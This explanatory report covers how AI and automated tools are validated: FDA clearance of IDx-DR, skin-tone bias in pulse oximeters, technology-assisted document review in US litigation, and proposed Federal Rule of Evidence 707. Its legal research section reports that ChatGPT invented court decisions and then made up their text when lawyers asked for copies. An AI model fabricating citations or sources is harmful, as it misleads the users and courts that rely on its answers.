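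IDx-DR is authorised only for adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss or blurred vision. Doctors may not use the program to look for other diseases, and the warnings mention glaucoma by name. Of 11 participants with a possible sign of glaucoma, six received a result of no more than mild retinopathy. Those results were not errors, but a patient could easily take one to mean "your eyes are fine". The program also does not treat patients, unlike the AI that writes prescriptions in Utah's pilots.

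According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the program. The company also accepts liability by contract, which the article describes as exceptional. This liability gives the people who chose the thresholds a financial reason to care about the errors.

### What clearance by equivalence requires

Few AI devices have had a trial like this. A manufacturer seeking clearance compares its product's intended use and technology with those of an earlier device, called the predicate. Windecker and colleagues point out that this comparison does not necessarily involve clinical testing, and that a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate. Requirements can be stricter for a particular category of device. For example, the special controls the FDA wrote for IDx-DR require later eye-screening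 programs to supply clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, and to test how results vary between users and cameras.

Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study in the FDA's public documents for 505 of the 903 devices, or 56%. The documents stated that 218 devices had no such study and did not say whether the other 180 had one. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, and 12 were randomised. The design of the remaining 259 was not specified. Only 183 devices had a published sensitivity. Fewer than a third of the studies gave separate information for men and women, and fewer than a quarter did so for age groups.

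These counts cover only public information, and some manufacturers may have given the FDA studies that its summaries omit. A missing trial is less worrying for a program that outlines organs on a scan for a radiologist to correct than for one that works without a specialist, as IDx-DR does. More than three-quarters of the devices belong to radiology, where a specialist often reads the image as well. This safeguard depends on the specialist continuing to look carefully. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) also conclude that gaps in testing make clinical oversight necessary.

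By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 14 months of the FDA's decision. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% for those whose documents stated that there was none. This difference is weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls, because products that included hardware had a recall rate of 12%, compared with 2% for software alone, and some of the recalls may have concerned faults that no accuracy study would have detected.

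Even an accurate device may not make patients healthier. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked 34 devices to registered prospective trials, three of which had measured outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. IDx-DR's trial, for example, showed that the program finds retinopathy, but researchers would also have to follow the patients it refers and see whether they get treatment to show that it saves sight.

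### How an average hid the pulse oximeter's errors

The pulse oximeter is much older than IDx-DR. It shines two wavelengths of light through a fingertip and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much of each the finger absorbs. The definitive measurement requires blood from an artery, so nurses and doctors rely on the oximeter many times a day. According to the FDA, manufacturers bring medical oximeters to market through the equivalence route, but they do test them on healthy volunteers. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples.

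Researchers usually summarize the results with the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each reading and the blood test. A typical oximeter has an error of 2 to 3 percentage points. According to the FDA, this means about two-thirds of readings fall within 2 or 3 points of the blood test and about 95% within 4 to 6. A device that meets its specification can therefore read 92% when the true value is 88%.

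Skin pigment also absorbs light, and clinicians had reported false readings in people with dark skin since the 1990s. The FDA's 2013 guidance asked for studies of at least ten people, according to MedTech Dive. At least two of them, or 15% of the group if that was more, had to have dark skin. A later analysis found that few manufacturers tested for bias by skin tone, according to Sleep Review.

Under this rule, a device could pass despite large errors on dark skin. Suppose that the typical error is 2 points for eight volunteers with light skin and 5 points for two with dark skin. The overall error is √((8 × 2² + 2 × 5²)/10) = 2.9, which passes a limit of 3. If five of the ten had dark skin, the overall error would be 3.8 and the same device would fail. A manufacturer who looked at the two groups separately would still have only two people from whom to estimate the error for everyone with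 dark skin.

In December 2020 researchers published a study comparing hospital patients' oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of the readings. They looked for hidden low oxygen, defined as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%.

| Patients | Hidden low oxygen, Black patients | Hidden low oxygen, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
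| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

In both groups of hospitals, reassuring pulse oximeter readings were wrong about three times as often for Black patients. At the time, doctors were using oximeter readings to decide which Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed or more oxygen.

The percentages depend on how common low oxygen is, as the share of correct alarms did for the water meter. If the Black patients had been sicker, more of them would have had hidden low oxygen even with an unbiased device. At Michigan, however, the gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation. They also calculated a measure that does not depend on how common low oxygen is. Given one patient with low oxygen and one without, the oximeter would give the lower reading to the patient with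 low oxygen 84% of the time for Black patients and 89% for white patients. Race was only a stand-in for skin colour, which nobody had measured.

The evidence on harm is less settled. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, found that patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently had worse outcomes than other patients. But it found insufficient evidence for firm conclusions about how much hidden low oxygen contributes to the difference in outcomes between racial groups.

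Complaints from hospitals were unlikely to expose the problem. In slides for its advisers, the FDA counted only a handful of adverse-event reports that mentioned a patient's race or skin colour. A nurse who sees 94% on the screen has no reason to draw arterial blood, and so never finds out that the true figure was 87%. Clearance by equivalence did not help either, because a new oximeter could match its predicate closely and have the same bias.

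### The 2025 draft, still unfinished

The FDA warned doctors and patients about the devices' limits in February 2021 and twice consulted outside experts. In January 2025 it published draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The draft raises the number of volunteers from ten to at least 150 and recommends at least 3,000 paired readings. Researchers would use the ten-shade Monk scale to sort volunteers by forehead colour into three groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each. The darkest group would therefore have at least 38 people. Because people judge the shades by eye, researchers would also measure skin colour with an instrument.

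The draft keeps the limit of 3 points on the overall error and adds limits on the differences between groups. When true saturation is above 85%, the average errors for any two groups must differ by less than 1.5 points. Between 70% and 85%, where oximeters are less accurate, the limit is 3.5 points. A similar test uses the instrument's measurements of the skin under the sensor. The manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that the device meets all these limits, so a lucky average from a small study would not be enough.

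A device that reads consistently too high on dark skin would fail these limits. A device whose readings are right on average for every group but more scattered in one group is less likely to fail, although scattered readings can also hide low oxygen. The overall limit gives some protection. In the earlier example, if a quarter of the volunteers had an error of 5 points and the rest 2, the total would be just over 3 and the device would fail. However, the tests would still use healthy volunteers, and the FDA's advisers had pointed out that poor circulation, which is common in very sick patients, also contributes to the errors.

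Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders* that companies and other interested parties asked the FDA to match the draft more closely to a forthcoming international standard and to justify the larger sample. The draft does explain the sample size, which is meant to give a good enough device at least an 80% chance of passing every test.

The FDA has still not finished its new pulse oximeter guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* (FDA) put it on a list of documents "under construction", below two priority lists. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency moved the final version up to the second priority list for the coming year, which contains documents it will publish if it has the resources. The 2013 recommendations remain in place until the final version is published, and even the new ones will not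 be binding.

In July 2026 Philips announced clearance for a sensor with an error of 1.6 points "across diverse skin tones" (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). Medtronic has also won clearance for an oximeter it describes as more consistent across skin tones. A low overall error leaves less room for large errors in any group, but a hospital choosing between the two would still want the error for each skin-tone group.

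### Changing a device after approval

If a manufacturer discovers that its oximeter reads too high on dark skin, it may be able to correct the software, but it normally needs a new clearance to do so. The rule requires one for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and for major changes to the intended use. Examples in the oximeter draft include a redesigned light sensor, a significantly different algorithm and use on children under 12.

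The FDA's 2018 decision on IDx-DR included a protocol for changes, which defined how large a change to the program had to be before the company needed a new clearance. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, obtained a new clearance for an update in 2021, according to Innolitics, and another for version 2.3 in 2022. For version 2.3, it reanalysed data from 850 participants in the original trial instead of recruiting new patients, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

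Reusing those data gave the company an excellent reference standard at little cost and let it compare versions directly. But a test set becomes less useful with repeated use. If developers try several versions and keep the one that scores best on the same 850 people, part of the improvement may be luck that will not carry over to new patients.

A change control plan lets a manufacturer change a device without seeking a new clearance each time. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in a law passed in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA approves it, the manufacturer may make any change consistent with it. The FDA can also require labelling that keeps users informed, performance standards for the changed device, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

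The FDA recommends that a plan for changing an AI device have three parts: a description of the changes, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening program wants to support a second camera. In its plan, the maker might name the camera and commit to photographing 500 new patients with it, comparing the program's results with a reference standard, and releasing the update under the plan only if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is above 80%. The maker could not use the plan to add glaucoma detection, because that would be a new intended use.

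With a plan, the FDA approves the test for an update before anyone knows the result, and it may not examine the result before patients encounter the new version. The advantage is that corrections reach patients sooner, and manufacturers have less reason to leave a known fault unfixed to avoid another application. But the plan is sound only if it compares each version with the right baseline. If each update may be one percentage point less sensitive than the version before, ten updates could each pass and together lower a program's sensitivity from 87% to 77%. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally authorised, would prevent this.

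The FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2026 included final guidance on plans for all kinds of device. Its top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle and a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Generative AI's open-ended answers are harder to score than IDx-DR's three possible answers.

No plan covers changes that the manufacturer did not make. Windecker and colleagues warn that an AI device can become less accurate when a clinic's patients change or when it buys new equipment, and they call for continuous monitoring. Restricting IDx-DR to one camera model deals with part of the equipment problem. Monitoring its accuracy is harder. Specialists examine the patients it refers and can count the false alarms, but the patients it clears go home without a full examination. To find the missed cases, a clinic would have to send some of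 those patients for one. At the rate in the trial, about 43 of every 1,000 would have the disease.

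## Lawyers' own tools: document search and AI legal research

When lawyers search a company's files with software, the worst mistakes are among the documents the program sets aside, which nobody would otherwise review. Clinics that screen eyes with IDx-DR have the same problem. Lawyers look for these mistakes by checking a sample of the documents set aside, and American courts have let them rely on such software for more than a decade. But when lawyers use AI to research the law, the courts expect them to check every citation themselves.

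### Recall, precision and misplaced confidence

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. A large company may have millions of emails, and someone has to find the relevant ones.

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant, like the share of the water meter's alarms that were real. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents and a search returns 500, of which 400 are relevant. Its recall is 40% and its precision is 80%. The lawyers can work out the precision by reading the 500 documents, but they can't work out the recall that way because they don't see the 600 relevant documents that the search missed.

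*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a keyword search system holding just under 40,000 documents for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. Paralegals who knew the case turned the lawyers' 51 requests into searches and revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

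The researchers then drew random samples from the parts of the remaining collection where they expected to find the most relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their searches had missed these documents. Across the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. The recall figure was an upper limit because the rest of the collection could have held more relevant documents.

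A keyword search finds a document only if the searcher guesses the words its writer used, and someone writing about an accident may call it an "incident" or a "problem". The computer scientist Gerard Salton objected that the searchers could have found more by widening their searches and accepting more irrelevant results. He may have been right, but they had no reason to try, since they thought they had already found 75% of the relevant documents.

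### Software against human reviewers

In predictive coding, a senior lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from these examples and scores the rest, so nobody has to guess which words the relevant documents contain. The lawyer corrects the software over several rounds until its predictions stabilize. The legal team then leaves the lowest-scoring documents unread, trusting that the software scored them correctly. Courts call this and similar methods technology-assisted review.

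Many lawyers regarded having people read every document as the gold standard. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, tested that belief with results from a 2009 research exercise hosted by NIST. Lawyers had written mock requests for documents, and two teams, from the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, used software to search 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company.

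For comparison, law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Grossman and Cormack used these judgments to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. Teams could appeal a reviewer's decision to a senior lawyer, whose answer counted as correct.

| Subject of request | Recall, software teams | Recall, manual review | Precision, software teams | Precision, manual review |
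|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software teams read an average of only 1.9% of the collection. Their lead in average precision was far too large to be luck, but their lead in average recall came from two requests and could have been luck. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that the manual reviewers had missed and considered the relevance of only 4% debatable. One of the missed documents was an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11am. A professional reviewer had marked it as irrelevant to a request about destroying documents.

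Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry, and he and Grossman chose these two teams out of eleven because they seemed most likely to beat manual review. The study shows what good software can do when experts use it, so a law firm can't assume that a product it buys will do as well. The Waterloo team also read every document it handed over, so it relied on the software only to decide which documents to leave out.

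### Approval without a pass mark

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first court opinion to approve predictive coding. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, already advocated the method and had commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's study. Five women had accused the advertising group Publicis and its subsidiary MSL of sex discrimination, and MSL had more than three million emails to search. Both sides accepted predictive coding in principle but disagreed about how to use it.

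MSL planned to train the software partly on a random sample of 2,399 emails, correct it over seven rounds, and then read another 2,399 chosen at random from the emails the software had discarded. A sample of that size can estimate any percentage to within two points, with 95% confidence. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs all the documents it used in training and checking, including irrelevant ones, unless they were legally privileged.

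The plaintiffs complained that nobody had said how many relevant emails the final sample could contain before the search counted as a failure. Peck thought it was too early to decide. He wrote that one damning email among the discards might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter. He had also refused to let MSL limit its review and production to the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at a cost of $5 each, before anyone had seen what that would leave out.

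The plaintiffs also invoked Rule 702 and *Daubert*. Peck answered that these govern expert evidence at trial, and MSL was not offering the software's results to a jury as a scientific finding. A court would admit or exclude each email on its own merits, regardless of how MSL had found it. Predictive coding therefore did not have to meet the standard that applies to firearms examiners.

Peck instead compared predictive coding with the alternatives. Reading three million emails would cost too much, and evidence from Grossman and Cormack and others suggested it would be no more accurate. Keyword searches had done badly in studies going back to Blair and Maron's. A district judge upheld Peck's orders two months later, according to eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*. In 2015, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party search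 its own documents this way, as quoted by Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*.

### How to sample the discards

The order in Gilbert (2018), *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about chicken prices, sets out a more detailed protocol. Maura Grossman, Cormack's co-author and the court-appointed special master, signed the order. The protocol divides the documents into three piles and sets a sample size for each. The other numbers in this table are invented.

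| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Discarded unread by the software | 800,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 20,000 |

A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 sampled documents, mixed together, without knowing which pile each came from or how anyone had marked it. Recall is the estimated share of all relevant documents that were found, here 90,000 out of 115,000, or 78%. The last sample contained 50 relevant documents but could easily have contained 40 or 60, so allowing for that uncertainty alone, recall is probably between 74% and 82%.

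Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but isn't conclusive. The other side receives any relevant, unprivileged documents found in the samples and can argue that they are new and important enough to justify more searching. The order doesn't explain where the range came from, but Grossman and Cormack had suggested that about 70% was the best recall anyone could reasonably expect, because people often disagree about relevance. A team that reads every document without software has to pass the same test, using a sample of 2,500 documents it rejected.

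The calculation leaves out documents that nobody put into the three piles. If the lawyers first ran a keyword search that kept only 80% of the relevant documents, overall recall would be 80% of 78%, or about 63%. The chicken protocol assumes someone has already established that the collection is adequate.

### Generative AI as the reviewer

Large language models can classify documents from written instructions, without a training sample. In an antitrust case, LinkedIn disclosed that it would run 25 keyword searches and then use Relativity aiR, a generative AI product, to make the final decision on each document the searches returned. People would check samples of those decisions. The plaintiffs didn't object to this use of AI, but they asked the court to forbid the keyword step and to make LinkedIn disclose its error figures, including the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents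 that are relevant.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026). *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that she treated the product as ordinary technology-assisted review. The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such a method. To get more information, the plaintiffs had to identify a specific deficiency, but they pointed only to the number of documents, 204,444.

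This makes it harder for plaintiffs to show that a search missed something, because the best evidence is a sample of the documents it discarded. They can still learn about gaps from witnesses or from other people's copies of emails, and Beeler let them return with objections to particular keywords. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* points out that her order is not binding precedent. Peck's current law firm, DLA Piper (2026), still regards recall, precision and elusion as important parts of a defensible AI review.

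Other parties have agreed to much more openness. In *James v. Cerebras*, another 2026 case in the same federal district, both sides accepted logs of changes to the AI's instructions, sampling of the discards at 95% confidence, and a maximum elusion rate of 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) advises lawyers to negotiate for such figures at the start, because a court may not order them later. Courts also differ on this. The day after *Schulte* appeared, a court in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant, as Berman and colleagues report. In March 2025, in a copyright case against Stability AI, a court in that district also wanted the discovery agreement to cover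 validation, according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*.

A search can meet the 3% elusion limit in *Cerebras* and still miss most of the relevant documents. In the chicken example, the elusion rate was 2.5% and recall was 78%. If the search had found only 10,000 relevant documents and left 20,000 among the same 800,000 discards, the elusion rate would still have been 2.5%, but recall would have been no more than 33%. Twigger says in *Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger* that the Cerebras parties also agreed to report recall. That figure would reveal such a shortfall.

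### Invented citations

No public body certifies AI tools for legal research, and a low error rate doesn't excuse a lawyer from checking what they produce. The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents and filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. When Judge Kevin Castel asked for copies of the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. He fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

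The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is influential but not binding, lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a subset of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read the rest. Before filing anything in court, however, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any mistakes.

Many lawyers have not done that check. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it held more than 500 cases from around the world, many of them involving people without lawyers. The total omits inventions that nobody noticed, and it cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI. AI misuse was among the main topics at a major meeting of judiciary leaders, according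 to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

Penalties have grown since *Mata*. In 2025 a special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief that contained false citations and had almost persuaded him. That year a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. In Alabama, a federal judge who thought fines were not working removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them.

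Specialist research tools search a database of real cases before answering, which should make fabricated answers rarer. When Stanford researchers tested such tools on more than 200 questions in 2024, Lexis+ AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers about 17% of the time and Westlaw's AI research tool about 33%. Those products are now old, and in October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four newer ones with lawyers on 200 questions. The lawyers scored 69% on average and the AI products between 74% and 78%. The comparison did not include the Lexis or Westlaw tools.

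### Why the answers differ

AI tools beat human performance at legal research in the Vals AI results, but that is not enough to justify treating legal research like document search. One difference is that a single mistake can do more harm in legal research. A document search with 78% recall is useful because the other side still receives most of the evidence, and nobody has vouched for each discarded email. A brief makes separate claims to a judge, and one invented precedent could decide the case.

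Sampling is also a poor way to find a rare mistake in a short document. If 1% of an AI tool's citations are false, independently of one another, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation. If exactly one is false, a lawyer who checks five of the 30 at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it. A lawyer can check all 30, which would be impractical with 800,000 discarded emails.

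The strictness also reflects which mistakes are easy to see. An opponent can look up an invented case in a minute and embarrass the lawyer who cited it. A relevant email that was wrongly discarded may never come to light, even though missing it could do just as much harm.

### When checking costs as much as the work

Suppose a lawyer would need ten hours to research a brief with 20 citations, and an AI tool does it in minutes. Confirming that a case exists takes about a minute, so checking all 20 takes about 20 minutes. A program could do this part by looking the cases up in a database. The duty to verify is clearly worth the time it takes here, and the lawyers in the sanctions cases had not carried it out.

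A cited case can be real and still not support the argument. If the lawyer needs 20 minutes to check whether each case supports the claim, checking takes nearly seven hours and the AI saves only about three. A busy lawyer has a strong incentive to skim, especially after finding that the first dozen citations are correct, and automation bias makes skimming more likely.

The duty works worst for cases the tool left out. American lawyers must tell the court about binding decisions that directly contradict their position, even if the other side has missed them. To be sure the AI hasn't left one out, a lawyer would have to repeat the ten hours of research. A lawyer who has checked only the 20 citations knows the tool's precision but not its recall, like the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study.

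To help with this problem, a law firm could first test the tool on 50 questions that its lawyers had already researched thoroughly, and count how often it missed an important case. Even if it missed none, by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the firm might still want someone to do the research by hand in a high-stakes case.

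## AI output offered as evidence: the proposed US Rule 707

Jurors can't check an AI program's output during a trial the way a lawyer can check an AI tool's answer by looking up the cases, so they depend on the judge to keep unreliable output away from them. Rule 702 sets out what the judge should check when an expert witness has used the program, but the judge may have no comparable rule to apply when the witness only ran it.

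### The gap

Suppose police put an image from a shop's camera into a facial recognition program, which names a suspect. If prosecutors call an expert who relied on the program, they must show under Rule 702 that its methods are reliable. If they instead call the officer who ran the program, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because he only reports the program's output and gives no opinion of his own. Prosecutors might not need the officer to testify, since another rule accepts a written certificate that a computer process produced a record.

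The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, described this gap in its May report. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints a starker example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

Two existing rules come close to filling the gap. Rule 901(b)(9) covers the output of a process or system and requires evidence that the results are accurate. But that evidence only has to be enough for a reasonable jury to find them accurate, whereas Rule 702 requires the judge to find that the method is more likely than not reliable. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else said outside court, because the other side cannot cross-examine the absent speaker. The committee thought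 this rule probably did not apply to AI, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with a program.

### What counts as a simple instrument?

The first draft of a new Rule 707 dates from November 2024, according to the National Law Review, and the committee published a revised version for comment in August 2025. That version applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

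The proposed rule's exemption for "simple scientific instruments" is hard to apply because "simple" can mean several things. The committee's reporter, its legal adviser, gave electric scales and blood pressure machines as examples of exempt devices, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. If "simple" means easy to use, a chatbot qualifies. If it means simple in its inner workings, many blood pressure machines don't qualify, because they estimate pressure from vibrations in the cuff with a formula that the manufacturer often keeps secret. If it means familiar, the pulse oximeter qualifies, even though it was familiar for decades while it overestimated oxygen levels in people with dark skin.

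A more useful test would be whether someone has recently compared the instrument's readings with a known standard. Scales would pass if they had a current calibration certificate. A breath analyser could pass too, despite its thousands of lines of code, but only with records like those New Jersey requires. The exemption would then depend on the individual machine's records as well as its type, so this test would save judges less work than a list of exempt devices.

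Most commenters also found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. The rule's first sentence already excluded most printouts, though, because a witness who reads out an email is not giving an expert opinion.

### The redraft, clause by clause

In May 2026 the committee considered a longer version that drops both the disputed term and the exemption. It has five parts.

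The party offering AI output must show that the output meets the same four conditions as expert testimony under Rule 702. The redraft lists the conditions in full instead of referring to Rule 702.

In a draft note, the committee lists what judges should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
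- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why it works

The second item matters a great deal for facial recognition. If a program wrongly matches only one pair of clear photographs in 10,000, police who use it to search 100,000 driving-licence photographs can still expect about ten false matches. Blurred pictures from a shop camera could produce more.

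The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof for every requirement except helpfulness to the jury. The note lists convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate as examples of such proof, but gives no figure for "low".

The committee chose this wording from three versions:

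| Version | To persuade the judge | To present the output to the jury |
|---|---|---|
| One | An expert, always | No expert required |
| Two (preferred) | An expert, with rare exceptions | No expert required |
| Three | An expert, always | An expert who can face cross-examination |

An expert may be unable to explain how a large neural network reached a particular answer. Under the draft note, judges should reject such output in most cases, but a party can overcome this if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. PCAST takes a similar approach to firearms examiners, whose judgments nobody can fully trace either. Under the note's approach, the expert and the "other proof" may rest on the same studies. The expert would then mainly answer questions about those studies, such as whether the test photographs were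 as blurred as the one in the case.

**Notice.** The party offering the evidence must notify the other side early enough to give it a fair chance to respond. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the rule from the start, wanted an exception for good cause because defendants may not know before trial that they will need an expert.

The rule would not cover facts that a court can accept without proof because they are beyond dispute, which is called taking "judicial notice". Courts already do this with distances from Google Maps. The Justice Department considers judicial notice too subjective to exempt accepted technologies reliably. Roth expects a transition period before judges agree on which technologies qualify.

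The committee took its definition of artificial intelligence from a federal law. The definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spreadsheet that forecasts a company's lost profits arguably fits. The committee's own example of AI evidence, a program that scores how similar two works of art are, fits less clearly, because a similarity score is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The Justice Department uses a different definition and pointed out that many tools used in court combine AI with other technology.

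### Cross-examining a machine

Under the preferred version, the expert may have to convince only the judge, and Roth assumed that a written statement could sometimes be enough to do that. After the judge admits the output, a witness who knows nothing about the program can present it to the jurors, who may never hear anyone defend it.

A lawyer can cross-examine a human expert about what she overlooked, who paid her, and whether a different fact would have changed her mind, but can't cross-examine a program. The draft note suggests that the opposing party can instead present data on the program's errors or call its own expert. It may also be able to show that the program has given inconsistent outputs, much as lawyers can already attack the credibility of an absent speaker whose words a court has admitted. The committee conceded that the lack of cross-examination would remain a concern, and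 suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. Such a warning is easy to give, but jurors still wouldn't know how often the program is wrong.

A program is easier to question than an expert in one respect, because anyone with access to it can darken a photograph and rerun the program as often as they like, while an expert can only say what she would have concluded from the darker photograph. But they need the version that produced the evidence, and the vendor may have replaced it or may refuse to license it to the defence. The answers to the note's questions about access and reproducibility therefore determine whether the other side can test the output at all.

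Asking a chatbot to justify its answer is much less useful. The justification is another output that needs checking, and it may not describe how the program arrived at the answer.

### Is the rule needed?

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as published, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department would prefer no rule. Its representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence, and that parties are not yet offering AI evidence without experts. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's aims but urged the committee to reject it, saying its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics similarly worried that a rule for admitting AI output without an expert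 could seem to invite parties to leave the expert out. Some opponents also predicted too many side disputes about admissibility, according to LexVisio (2026). The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, called the rule overly broad, as Proskauer reports.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were seeing it in their own cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule on the grounds that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

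Neither side has counted how often this happens. The shortage of published rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a judge who admits a printout without objection has no reason to write an opinion about it. Most federal defendants also plead guilty, so nobody tests the evidence against them at trial. The public defenders are better placed to notice such cases than someone searching legal databases, but they would also benefit from stricter rules for prosecutors.

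Owens and Roth both suggested limiting the rule's scope by distinguishing software that copies data from software that draws inferences from it. For example, police use a tool called Cellebrite to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if the software also infers which of the owner's contacts are important, that conclusion should meet the same standard as an analyst's. Roth said that at present a judge could admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702, which she considered untenable. Their distinction is easier to apply than "simple" because it depends on what the program did in the case, regardless of the kind of machine it ran on.

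People who want a rule also disagree about whether it should always require an expert. Some commenters say it should. Others think unbiased validation tests should be enough, and that a strict requirement would become outdated if AI systems could one day validate themselves. An expert is valuable when the dispute is about whether a study fits the case, as it would be with the blurred photograph. If independent laboratories have thoroughly tested a program on the same task, an expert may add little, and a poor defendant with helpful AI evidence might be unable to pay the expert's fee.

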